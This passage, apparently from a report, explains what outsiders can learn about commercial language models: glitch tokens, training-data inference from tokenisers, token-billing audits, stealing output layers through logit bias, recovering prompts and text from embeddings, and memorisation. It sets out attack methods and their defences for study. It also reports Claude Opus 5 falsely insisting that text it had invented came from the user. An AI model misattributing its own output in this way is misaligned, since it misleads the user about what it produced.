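Even the first row is probably too high as an estimate of under-training. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens, or 0.4 per cent of the vocabulary, in Llama3 8B, an earlier model with a vocabulary of the same size. Their test was deliberately strict and covered only the tokens most likely to be under-trained, while Tang and colleagues tested every entry and required an exact copy. The larger Llama-3.1-70B also failed on about 6,000 fewer entries than the 8B version, although their vocabularies are the same size. Some failures therefore seem to depend on the model's general ability.

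Tang and colleagues defend the counting test by pointing out that at least 80 per cent of each vocabulary passes it, so the models can evidently count characters. But the characters in long or unusual entries may be harder to count, however often those entries occurred in training. The cause matters less to a customer, because a program that copies product codes will fail if the model can't reproduce them.

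### Repairing a token from outside the model

Tang and colleagues first tried to repair faulty tokens by deleting the merges that create them, so that the model receives each token's parts instead. This fixed 37 per cent of the failing tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 41 per cent in Qwen3.8-27B, but it broke so many healthy tokens that the overall failure rate rose in both models.

For example, in the small vocabulary above, removing the merge that creates "hat" also stops BPE from building "that" and "chat". In the Qwen model, removing the faulty entry "rastructure" split "Infrastructure", which had worked before, into three tokens, and the model then failed on that word too.

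GlitchPatch runs the tokeniser with its merges unchanged, then uses a lookup table to replace each known faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text. To build the table, the program finds possible replacements made of healthy tokens and ranks them with a quick estimate. It then tries up to eight in full prompts and keeps the best only if it also passes a separate set of tests.

This fixed an average of 85.10 per cent of failing tokens across the ten models, ranging from 80.50 to 91.04 per cent. The average failure rate fell from 14.88 to 2.27 per cent of the vocabulary. No healthy token got worse when tested alone, because the table never replaces healthy tokens.

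The headline figure may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the program chose replacements by testing the same three skills, though with different wording. Tang and colleagues also tried more practical tasks on five models, such as answering questions about a named thing and completing an identifier in program code. Average accuracy rose from 45.2 to 67.8 per cent, which still left almost a third of the answers wrong. They also placed failing tokens in 1,000 harmful requests per model. The share of unsafe answers fell from 23.4 to 6.1 per cent after the repair, so providers also have a safety reason to fix these tokens.

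Some entries have no possible replacement. In Qwen3.8-27B this applied to 5 per cent of the failing tokens, mostly single bytes and other short units. The provider must also rebuild the table whenever it changes the model, and rebuilding took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors. A customer who can send only text can't use the method. They can add a space or rephrase the prompt, but that changes the text.

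### Reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Neither of the sources they cite establishes this.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post by a user called Hruss, describes a fault in Claude Opus 5 that is triggered by a short phrase of ordinary English words followed by a dash. Hruss first suspected that Claude was showing other users' prompts, but came to think that it was inventing the rest of a message that looked unfinished. When asked, Claude insisted that the invented text had come from the user.

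This explanation fits the details better than an under-trained token does. Hruss could add a word to the phrase and get a story or a mathematical proof, so the model evidently understood it. Other accounts suggest that the fault is intermittent. *What Claude saw below* reports an ordinary reply at the first attempt, and a blogger at Austin's Nerdy Things sent the model punctuation 649 times to study a related trigger. Someone discussing that trigger on X had also suggested that the model took the user's turn to be unfinished.

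The citation for GPT-6 is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about an endless loop of repeated tokens. Such loops can have several causes, so an unconfirmed report of one doesn't show that a particular vocabulary entry was responsible.

Strange text can also come from a hardware or software fault. In February 2024 ChatGPT produced nonsensical text. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced it to an optimisation that made some graphics processors calculate incorrectly, so the model picked slightly wrong token numbers. Such a fault affects many unrelated prompts and ends when the provider repairs its servers. But an under-trained token should keep causing errors in different sessions, and the errors should become rarer when the tester writes the same thing using other tokens.

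### What a vocabulary reveals about its training text

Suppose all three uses of "chat" in the worked example had come from one website. BPE would not have created that entry without the site, so anyone who found "chat" in the finished vocabulary would have reason to think that the developer had used the site's text. Testing whether particular data was in a training set is called membership inference. OpenAI's tokenisers contain a comparable entry, "davidjl", which Tong and colleagues attribute to a Reddit user's data.

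Researchers have struggled to evaluate membership inference on large models, because they rarely know the training data and can't afford to train such a model themselves. Tokenisers are cheap to train. Tong and colleagues took about 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites, trained tokenisers on a random half of the sites and tried to work out which half they had used.

Their most accurate method trains 96 comparison tokenisers on samples of similar text, some including the site in question and some not. It then finds the entries that appear only when the site is included and counts how many are in the target vocabulary. Another method, which needs less computation, trains one comparison tokeniser and looks for an entry that is rare overall but occurs mainly on that site.

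The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen site from the training half scores higher than one from the other half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC, 80,000 entries | AUC, 200,000 entries | Training sites found at 1% false alarms, 200,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of distinctive entries | 0.693 | 0.771 | 34.6% |
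| Rare entries concentrated on one site | 0.610 | 0.740 | 27.9% |
| Similarity of the order of merges | 0.493 | 0.495 | 0.9% |

The order of merges gave no useful information, because the common words found on every site dominate it. The other two methods worked better on larger vocabularies, which have room for rarer strings. This is awkward for developers, who like large vocabularies because they encode text in fewer tokens.

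An AUC of 0.771 is a clear result but would be weak evidence against a particular company. Half of the sites in the experiment were in the training data. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, testing 1,000 sites from each half would produce 346 correct accusations and 10 wrong ones. If only 100 of 10,000 candidate sites were in the data, the method would find about 35 of them but wrongly accuse 99 others, so roughly three in four accusations would be false.

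The tests also require the investigator to sample text similar to the developer's, and they identify the tokeniser's training text, which may differ from the model's. For example, Alibaba's Qwen models extend a tokeniser from OpenAI, so an odd entry in their vocabulary may reflect text that OpenAI collected. A match is best treated as a reason to ask the developer about its data.

Tong and colleagues propose removing rare entries from the vocabulary as a defence. This partly protects the data, but the tokeniser then needs more tokens for the same text, and large data sets can remain detectable. Land and Bartolo suggested limiting how much a single document can add to the count of a pair, to address under-trained tokens. A similar limit for each website might also protect privacy, since it would stop one site from creating an entry by itself.

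### Why customers can't easily check the bill

With a published tokeniser, customers can count the tokens in their own prompts and compare the result with the provider's count. Instructions that the provider adds may explain a difference, but a large one is worth asking about. Recounting the model's answer is less reliable, because the tokeniser gives only the canonical number of tokens, and the model may have used more to write the same text. Customers can't recount hidden reasoning at all.

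Suppose a model costs 20 dollars per million output tokens and a customer sends it 1,000 requests. Each answer has 500 visible tokens and 4,500 tokens of hidden reasoning, so the bill is

1,000 × 5,000 × 20 / 1,000,000 = 100 dollars.

If the provider reports 5,400 reasoning tokens per request instead of 4,500, the bill rises to 118 dollars. The customer can recount only the visible text, which accounts for 10 dollars, and that part looks correct in both cases.

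In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied three proposed methods of auditing such bills. They acted as a dishonest provider and tried to report as many extra tokens as possible without being detected.

| What the auditor checks | Average over-reporting that went undetected |
|---|---|
| Whether samples of the hidden reasoning fit the answer | 1,469% |
| Whether the count matches a prediction from the prompt and answer | 247% |
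| Whether counts for fully visible text look plausible over many requests | 50.85% |

The first result means a provider could charge about 1,569 dollars for reasoning that should cost 100 dollars. These are the highest figures for each method, and the 247 per cent also depended on the provider supplying misleading data to train the auditor's prediction program. Hoque and colleagues didn't accuse any real company of doing this.

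All three methods failed for a similar reason. The auditor checked something related to the token count, and the provider controlled the evidence. Making the reasoning visible helped a lot but didn't solve the problem, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways and errors in different requests can offset each other in the auditor's statistics.

Hoque and colleagues suggest counting tokens inside protected hardware that the provider can't alter. The hardware would sign a receipt for each request, which would verify the count for visible text. For hidden reasoning, the hardware would also have to prove that the model had produced the tokens, since a provider could otherwise submit padding and get a valid receipt for it. A third party could also rerun the requests. The researchers haven't built any of these systems, and the cost of running them at scale is still unclear.

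Token counts can be useful evidence even without an audit. In *Regression*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that GPT-5.5 sometimes returned its answer twice. The number of billed tokens indicated that the model had generated both copies, which ruled out a display error in the customer's own program. OpenAI didn't confirm the cause in that exchange.

### An audit of 15 services

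A provider can also overcharge while counting every token correctly, by secretly making the model write more. A hidden instruction to give fuller explanations would be enough. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this on four open models. Each made the average answer at least ten times as long, mostly without much loss of accuracy. An earlier technique, which leaves the text unchanged but reports a longer token sequence for it, raised the token count to only 1.3 to 1.5 times the original.

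The audit relies on inflated answers being hard to lengthen further. The auditor sends each of 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with a request for more detail. If the service doesn't inflate its answers, the second answer should be much longer. If the second answer is only slightly longer, or is shorter, the service may already be inflating its answers.

In tests on the open models, the audit detected manipulation 85.1 per cent of the time, averaged over providers that manipulate between none and all of their requests. The average false alarm rate was below 2 per cent, but the rate reached 7.3 per cent for one model whose only extra instruction was to be a helpful assistant.

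In September 2026 Chen and colleagues reported that the audit had flagged seven of 15 outside services that sell access to GPT models. If all 15 were honest and each had a 7.3 per cent chance of a false alarm, fewer than one in 10,000 such surveys would flag seven or more, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Another innocent explanation is that the newer models may respond less to a request for detail than the open models on which the researchers set the threshold. The audit flagged seven of the ten services that offered GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5.6 Luna, but none of the four that offered the older GPT-4o mini. Six of the seven flagged services also scored exactly at the threshold. However, services that advertised the same model sometimes got different results, which would be surprising if the model were the only cause. Running the audit on the same models through OpenAI's own API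 would help to separate these possibilities.

Chen and colleagues don't name the services and say that an alarm doesn't prove intent. They also cite a separate audit that found billing deviations of up to 62.8 per cent among companies that resell access to models. Customers can limit their losses by capping answer length or total spending, although a cap doesn't detect overcharging.

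## What knowledge of embeddings and the output layer reveals

A model's output layer calculates every token's score from the same vector, a list of numbers much shorter than the list of scores, and this leaves a pattern in the scores. In 2024, two groups of researchers used that pattern to estimate the vector's length, called the hidden dimension, in OpenAI models. One group also copied a layer of weights from two of the models.

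### Three vectors called embeddings

Researchers use the word "embedding" for three different vectors.

| Vector | What it represents | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | One vocabulary entry, the same in every prompt | The provider |
| Last internal vector | All the text so far, as the basis for the next token | The provider |
| Text embedding | A whole passage | The customer who requested it |

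Under-trained tokens are a problem with input embeddings. The last internal vector is the h in the formula ℓ = Wh, and all the methods for studying the output layer depend on it. Text embeddings are a separate product. A customer's program sends a passage and receives a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the vectors are useful for search.

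### Why the scores fit in a smaller space

The matrix W has a row for each of the v vocabulary entries and a column for each of the d numbers in h. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in h and adds the results. In practice v is much larger than d. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4096. All 32,000 logits therefore depend on the same 4096 numbers in h and can't vary independently.

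Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of two. The table shows its logits for three prompts, whose final hidden vectors are (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 3).

| Token | Row of W | h = (2, 1) | h = (0, 1) | h = (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The logits for the third prompt are 0.5 times those for the first plus 2.5 times those for the second, because the third prompt's vector, (1, 3), is the same combination of the first two, (2, 1) and (0, 1), and multiplying by W preserves linear combinations. For token C, the logit is 0.5 × 3 + 2.5 × 1 = 4.

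The same holds for a model of any size. If w_1 to w_d are the columns of W, then

Wh = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + … + h_d w_d.

Every list of logits is a mixture of the same d columns, so all the outputs lie in a space of at most d dimensions, however large the vocabulary is. In the tiny model, C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, and D's is always their difference, so the model could never produce a list such as (1, 3, 4, 0).

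Log-probabilities differ from the logits by an unknown constant for each prompt. Finlayson and colleagues remove this constant by subtracting each list's average from its entries. The first list, (2, 1, 3, 1), becomes (0.25, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75), and the result would be the same if the API had first subtracted 10 from every entry. After the averages are subtracted, the lists still combine in the proportions 0.5 and 2.5.

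### Reading the hidden dimension from the outputs

An investigator who doesn't know d can collect outputs for many prompts and find the point at which further outputs are only mixtures of earlier ones. The usual tool is singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in which a set of vectors spreads out and gives each one a singular value that measures the spread. The three lists in the table have singular values of 6.44, 2.55 and 0. Two are above zero, so the hidden dimension is two.

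Real measurements contain rounding errors, so the remaining singular values are tiny but rarely zero. The investigator therefore looks for a sudden drop. For example, if an error changed the last −2 in the table to −2.01, the third singular value would be about 0.002, still more than 1,000 times smaller than the second.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested the method on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). It gave the correct number of dimensions for LLaMA 7B (4096) and LLaMA 65B (8192). It was one too low for GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, and the researchers attributed the Pythia error to the model's type of normalisation. The only large error was for GPT-2 Small, where the method gave 757 instead of 768, but closer inspection showed that the model's outputs occupy only 757 dimensions. The method thus measures how many dimensions a model uses, which may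 be fewer than its designers provided.

The investigator needs more outputs than the model has hidden dimensions. With fewer than 2048 outputs from Pythia 1.4B, every new output looked independent of the others, so there was no drop in the singular values.

### What the researchers obtained from OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try the method on five of its models, and later confirmed that all five measurements were correct.

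| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of measuring it | Output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1024 | $1 | Recovered for $4 |
| babbage | 2048 | $2 | Recovered for $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1536 | $2 | Not attempted, estimated at $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | Not attempted, estimated at $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | Not attempted, estimated at $8,000 |

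The researchers recovered W multiplied by an unknown d × d matrix, not W itself. In the tiny model, doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every h would leave all the logits unchanged. Many other changes cancel out in the same way, so no number of requests can show which version the provider uses. When the researchers compared their result with OpenAI's real weights and allowed for the unknown matrix, the typical error was below 0.0007.

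Carlini and colleagues recovered the output matrix but none of the transformer layers, which hold most of a large model's weights. In LLaMA 7B, the output matrix has 32,000 × 4096, or about 131 million, weights, roughly 2 per cent of the total. The method can't recover earlier layers because it relies on a purely linear calculation, and those layers aren't linear. The recovered matrix alone isn't enough to run ada. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence, but their attack was the first to extract precise information of this kind from a deployed transformer. They deleted the data afterwards.

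Finlayson and colleagues estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo has 4096 dimensions, but that figure is less certain than it looks. They saw the drop in singular values between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They chose 4096 because they reasoned that faulty outputs would inflate the measurement and that designers usually choose a power of two. If 504 of their nearly 6,000 outputs had been corrupted, a model with 4096 dimensions would appear to have 4,600. That is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't always use powers of two, since babbage-002 has 1536 dimensions and GPT-2 XL has 1600. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650, and 4096 is a reasonable guess below it. Carlini and colleagues know the sizes of the two versions they measured but can't publish them.

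Finlayson and colleagues also suggested, on weaker evidence, that the model might use about 7 billion parameters for each token, since most known models of that width do. The model's total parameter count could be much higher, because some models contain many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few for each token.

A complete output matrix can reveal something about the training text, at least when the weights are public. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applied singular value decomposition to the output matrices of three open models and listed the tokens that stood out in each direction. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the most coherent group consisted of English words with the long s that printers used before the nineteenth century, which suggests that Google trained the model on many scanned old books. Interpreting such groups is partly a matter of judgement. The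 method wouldn't transfer directly to the matrix recovered from ada, because the unknown d × d matrix mixes the directions.

### How providers changed their APIs

The researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), recounts the disclosure. They had the idea in 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies in December and waited 90 days. Google then changed its API to limit the use of logit bias together with log-probabilities, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. Logit bias had let customers bring chosen tokens into the short list of log-probabilities, and so see log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary a few tokens at a time. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't exposed.

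Some of OpenAI's customers had to work out the change for themselves. In the forum discussion *Logit_bias does not work now*, one reported that the bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities. This customer had been raising the scores of a few tokens so that only those would appear in the list of top log-probabilities, a harmless way to compare a fixed set of answers. In another discussion, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user noticed that the list could now contain 20 tokens instead of five, which would have made up for some of the loss.

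Carlini and colleagues estimated that the change makes the method about ten times as expensive, but it doesn't rule the method out. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that cost is also a weak defense because once one person has mapped a large model's output space and published the result, everyone else can recover full outputs cheaply. In the tiny model, for example, anyone who knows that C = A + B and D = A − B needs only two logits to work out all four. For a service like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that a published map would reduce the requests needed per output from 20,000 to 800.

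Providers have other options, most of which also have drawbacks for customers. They can remove logit bias or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens. They can add noise to the scores, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Carlini and colleagues also proposed disguising the model's width by adding extra columns to W and feeding them small random numbers. The predictions hardly change, but the investigator measures the wrong width. In a demonstration, GPT-2 Small appeared to have 1024 dimensions instead of 768.

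Google has since become more restrictive. In *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a forum discussion online in October 2025, a reply treated logit bias as a feature request for the Gemini API. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a reply to J_Kvt described the absence of log-probabilities from Gemini 3 models as intended. Forum replies are weaker evidence than documentation, but both replies fit the general trend.

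### What 20 log-probabilities reveal

Providers save money by storing numbers in formats with fewer digits. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, showed how to tell from log-probabilities which format the logits use, even when the customer cannot set a logit bias.

Suppose a number format could store only multiples of 0.25, and a model produced logits of 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75. The log-probabilities would be −0.528, −1.278 and −2.028, which look irregular. But adding 0.028 to each gives −0.5, −1.25 and −2. Because the same shift turns every value into a multiple of 0.25, it is strong evidence that the original logits were multiples of 0.25 too. Real formats are finer and their spacing varies, which is why the researchers needed 20 values.

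By this test, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format called BF16. Competitors gain little from knowing this, but it might be more useful to customers, who could detect if a provider quietly switched its logits to a lower-precision format. However, the format of the logits doesn't show how the provider stores the rest of the model.

### Signatures in a model's scores

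The rule that C equals A plus B can help identify the tiny model. If someone claims a list of scores came from that model, a checker can test whether the scores follow the rule. A forger could still pass this test by learning the rule from two outputs and then inventing any number of lists that follow it.

In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) proposed using a second constraint that is much harder to fake. Nearly all current models normalise the last internal vector, or rescale it to a fixed length, and then usually multiply each of its numbers by a factor learned in training. Vectors of a fixed length lie on a circle in two dimensions, or a sphere in more, and the factors stretch this into an ellipse or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

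The earlier example left this step out. If the tiny model normalised its vectors and then doubled the first number, every h would satisfy

(h_1 / 2)² + h_2² = 1.

The vector (1.2, 0.8) is on the ellipse, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and it gives logits of 1.2, 0.8, 2 and 0.4. A forger who knew only the rules for C and D might submit 1, 1, 2 and 0. That list obeys both rules, but its first two numbers give 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so it isn't on the ellipse and the checker rejects it.

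The researchers tried this check on outputs from four open models: Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT oss. They also adjusted each model's outputs to fit the linear rules of the others, as a forger would. The true source was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The check also distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from a version saved shortly before the end of training.

To forge this signature by any known method, an attacker must first work out the ellipse. Its equation has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and the attacker needs about one complete output for each.

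| Model | Hidden dimension | Outputs needed | Cost at September 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| A model the size of Llama 3 70B | 8192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million, at the price of gpt-4-turbo |

Solving for the coefficients is even harder. The time grows with the sixth power of d, so doubling the hidden dimension multiplies it by 64. Finlayson and colleagues extrapolated from trials with up to 256 dimensions that solving for the coefficients of a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years on 64 processor cores. They caution against relying on such a long extrapolation and can't rule out an undiscovered shortcut. They call the signature "forgery-resistant", which is a weaker claim than the guarantees cryptographers expect.

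The researchers suggest that a trusted third party could hold the equation of each provider's ellipse. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the saved scores against the ellipse. This would work only if the user had received log-probabilities, because ordinary text has no such signature. A dishonest user could also collect genuine outputs from different prompts and combine them into an answer the model never gave. To prevent this, they propose keeping a record of all outputs or checking whether each one fits the text before it. The third party would need to be trustworthy because anyone who knows the ellipse can produce scores that lie on it.

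### A leak through rounding

Logits of 30 and 28 give two tokens probabilities of 88.1 and 11.9 per cent. Logits of 29.875 and 27.875 give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the logits matters. In exact arithmetic, the choice of token after a logit bias also depends only on differences, so a customer should have no way to learn the overall level of the logits.

*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) showed that rounding can reveal a token's logit, the score a model gives that token before converting scores to probabilities. Computers store logits with a limited number of binary digits, and the gap between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two. In the common 32-bit format, the gap is about 0.0000019 just below 32 and 0.0000038 just above it.

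Suppose a customer adds 2 to the first score and 4 plus a tiny amount to the second. The tiny amount is more than half of the smaller gap but less than half of the larger one.

| | Scores (30, 28) | Scores (29.875, 27.875) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities before the bias | 88.1% and 11.9% | 88.1% and 11.9% |
| Exact scores after the bias | 32 and slightly more than 32 | 31.875 and slightly more than 31.875 |
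| Stored scores after rounding | 32 and 32 | 31.875 and the next value up |
| Chosen token | The first, if ties go to the first | The second |

Above 32, the extra amount is too small to register, so the two tokens tie. Below 32, it rounds up and the second token wins, so the customer sees a different token even though the original probabilities were identical.

Chen and Gong ran their tests on their own computers with vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three widely used open-source programs for running language models. Using only the chosen tokens, they recovered exact logits from a small Qwen3 model for all 128 prompts they tried on each program, averaging about 119 requests per prompt. They didn't test any commercial service.

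The overall level of the logits is of little use by itself, but it lets an investigator detect a row of numbers added equally to every row of W, which earlier work on output matrices missed. Chen and Gong recovered this part as well for a miniature model with 512 tokens and 64 dimensions, again up to an unknown mixing matrix. Even for such a small model, the run that used the fewest token choices needed about 1.4 million, nearly all of them to find the differences between scores.

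A busy hosted service would be a much harder target. The method needs logit bias, a model that always picks the highest-scoring token, and logits that stay the same from one request to the next. Servers usually process several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the last digits of the logits. When Chen and Gong changed the group size from one to four, 15 of 16 recovered pairs of scores differed. Services that have removed logit bias aren't exposed to this method.

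Subtracting the largest score from every score before adding the bias fixes the problem. Both pairs in the example then become 0 and −2, so later steps give the same result for each. In a controlled test, 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons between shifted versions of the same scores produced different tokens, and the fix reduced this to zero. Subtracting the maximum after adding the bias made no difference, because the rounding had already happened.

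The repair has small side effects. It didn't change the chosen token for any of 9,216 random biases, but it did for 369 of 3,168 that Chen and Gong had placed very close to a tie. Penalties for repetition can also depend on the overall level of the logits, so developers need to be careful about the order in which they apply the repair and the penalties. When the work appeared, Chen and Gong were still preparing reports for the maintainers of the three programs, so current versions may not contain the repair.

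### Recovering text from its embedding

Customers who buy text embeddings receive the full vector, so the provider can't rely on hiding it. The risk falls mainly on people whose text a company has converted into vectors and stored for search. The company may treat those vectors as harmless because people can't read them.

A vector usually has more than enough capacity to hold the text it represents. A passage of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains at most 32 × log₂(100,000), or about 530, bits of information, while a vector of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 16,000 bits. This doesn't prove that the text is recoverable, because an embedding model could in theory discard most of it. But a search system has to distinguish a note about asthma from a note about a fracture, so the vector must preserve much of the meaning, and often the names and numbers too.

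Someone who obtains a stored vector and can use the same embedding model can also check guesses about the original text. Suppose a hospital's stored vector is (0.6, 0.8). If a guess about asthma gives (0.5, 0.87) and one about a fracture gives (0.96, 0.28), their cosine similarities to the stored vector are 0.99 and 0.80, so asthma is the better guess. With a thousand numbers instead of two, the comparison can be sensitive to single words. A program can also learn to convert vectors directly into text by training on pairs of passages and their embeddings. By 2023 researchers had recovered full passages this way.

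Log-probabilities carry similar information, because they depend on the model's entire input, including any hidden instructions. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a method that recovers hidden prompts from the probabilities at several successive tokens. The low-rank pattern makes this practical, because a list of 100,000 log-probabilities contains only about as many independent numbers as the hidden dimension. The method can therefore compress each list without losing information and process several at once.

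A company can protect stored embeddings by restricting access to them as strictly as to the original text. Deleting the text while keeping its vectors isn't enough. Adding noise makes exact recovery harder, but too much noise spoils the search results. The company can also rotate all the vectors by a secret amount. Rotation preserves the similarity between any two vectors, so searches still work, but an outsider can't check a guess at the text against a stored vector. This protection fails if the attacker knows the text behind enough of the vectors to work out the rotation.

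### Imitating an embedding model

Each paid request to an embedding service also produces a training example for a copy of the provider's model. The customer knows the passage x and the provider's vector f(x), and can train another model g to minimize the squared distance between g(x) and f(x). A single vector gives the copy hundreds or thousands of numbers to match, whereas a text label might give it one word.

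The data can be cheap. At 10 cents per million tokens, embedding a million passages of 200 tokens each would cost 20 dollars, although training the copy would cost extra. The copy doesn't need the same number of layers or the same weights. Carlini and colleagues distinguish stealing a model's accuracy on some task from reproducing the model faithfully on every input, and someone training an imitation aims for task accuracy. A copy trained on news articles might give quite different vectors from the original for medical notes.

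Imitation can also make text recovery harder to detect, because an attacker with a good copy can check guesses without sending the provider any suspicious requests.

Providers have no complete defence, because a vector that is accurate enough for search is also accurate enough to train a copy on. They can limit the number of requests, forbid imitation in their terms of service and look for accounts that embed large, unusually varied collections of text. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers can often evade systems meant to detect model stealing, and a customer indexing a library may look much like someone building a copy. Response times may also reveal some of the model's architecture.

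### Secrecy and accountability

Providers say they keep details of their models private because the details are expensive to develop and might help attackers. But customers can use some of the same methods as attackers to check on the provider. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) showed how an auditor could interpret changes in a model's scores and in the space those scores occupy.

| Scores for a fixed prompt | Output space | Likely explanation |
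|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | New hidden instructions, or retraining that left the output layer alone |
| Changed | Changed in only a few directions | A cheap form of retraining called LoRA |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full retraining |

In a test on saved versions of a small Pythia model, an output from one version didn't fit the output space of the versions saved just before and after it. Detecting LoRA updates was left to later research. An auditor could also use the same test to catch a company selling an open model in breach of its licence, although the company might escape detection by retraining the model slightly.

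The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* can monitor a model regularly without the whole output space. It compares average log-probabilities over time and needs only one output token per request, so a customer could run it often at little cost. It also tolerates the small random differences between replies that would make a simpler comparison unreliable.

Customers can't run any of these checks once a provider stops returning log-probabilities. They then have to use less direct evidence of a model's identity, such as patterns in its text. Keeping the hidden dimension secret seems, by itself, a poor reason to give up these checks. Knowing the dimension doesn't let a competitor rebuild the model, and OpenAI had already retired ada and babbage when their sizes became public.

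The recovery of hidden prompts is a better reason for restriction, because it can harm the businesses that wrote them. Detailed probabilities also make it easier to train an imitation of the model. Finlayson and colleagues reply that their method only makes these two existing threats cheaper to carry out, but a large enough drop in cost can make a theoretical threat practical.

A provider could reduce these risks and still allow outside checks. It could return only the chosen token's log-probability, which is enough for some monitoring but reveals far less about the output space. It could also give vetted auditors the full scores under a contract that protects customers' prompts. Ordinary customers would then have to trust the auditors, but at present most must trust the provider to tell them which model is answering.

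## What knowledge of training objectives reveals

Providers all train their language models in much the same way. A model first learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, which is called pre-training, and then learns to behave like an assistant in post-training. A tester who knows what each stage rewards can predict which texts a model has probably memorised and why an ordinary test may miss them.

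### The next-token loss

During pre-training, a program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow and adjusts the weights to reduce an error score called the loss. For a passage of T tokens, x_1 to x_T, the usual loss is

L = −(1/T) × [log p(x_1) + log p(x_2 | x_1) + … + log p(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1})].

Here p(x_2 | x_1) is the probability the model gives the second token after reading the first. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, the loss at that position is 0. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30.

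A model can lower its loss by learning grammar, facts and style, which help it predict almost any text. But the rules of English don't help it predict the last four digits of a stranger's phone number. If the model assigns equal probability to all ten digits, its loss is about 2.30 nats per digit, and it can reduce that loss only by memorizing the number.

The more often a passage appears in the training data, the more a model can reduce its total training loss by memorising it. For example, a model might give each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.1 from general knowledge alone, and 0.99 after memorising the passage.

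| | General knowledge only | Passage memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Loss added up over the passage | 115 | 0.5 |
| Loss if the passage occurs 1,000 times | 115,129 | 503 |
| Chance of writing the whole passage exactly | 1 in 10^50 | 61% |

Memorising the passage reduces loss by about 115 units if it occurs once and by about 115,000 if it occurs 1,000 times. A model has a limited number of weights, so it reduces loss most by storing text that recurs. Licence notices, famous poems and widely copied web pages are likely candidates for memorisation.

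Training on the same data several times has a similar effect, because every pass repeats every document. Nasr and colleagues could extract a larger share of the data from models trained for more passes. Larger models also reproduce more text. Long copies of public text made up 0.29 per cent of LLaMA 7B's output and 0.79 per cent of LLaMA 65B's.

### Discoverable and extractable memorisation

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorisation, a fact about a model's weights, from extraction, a fact about its output. A model can store a passage that no tester has yet got it to produce. Researchers usually measure memorisation through extraction, so they tend to underestimate how much a model has memorised.

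Nasr and colleagues call a passage discoverably memorised if the model completes it correctly when given its beginning. For example, a tester who has the training data might enter the first 50 tokens of a software licence and receive the next 50 exactly.

A passage is extractably memorised if someone without the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it. For example, a tester might enter a few words from an encyclopedia and receive a stranger's email signature that matches one on a web page word for word.

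The researchers compared the two on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data. The table divides 16,647 training sequences by whether each test found them.

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not extractable | 3,211 | 11,019 |

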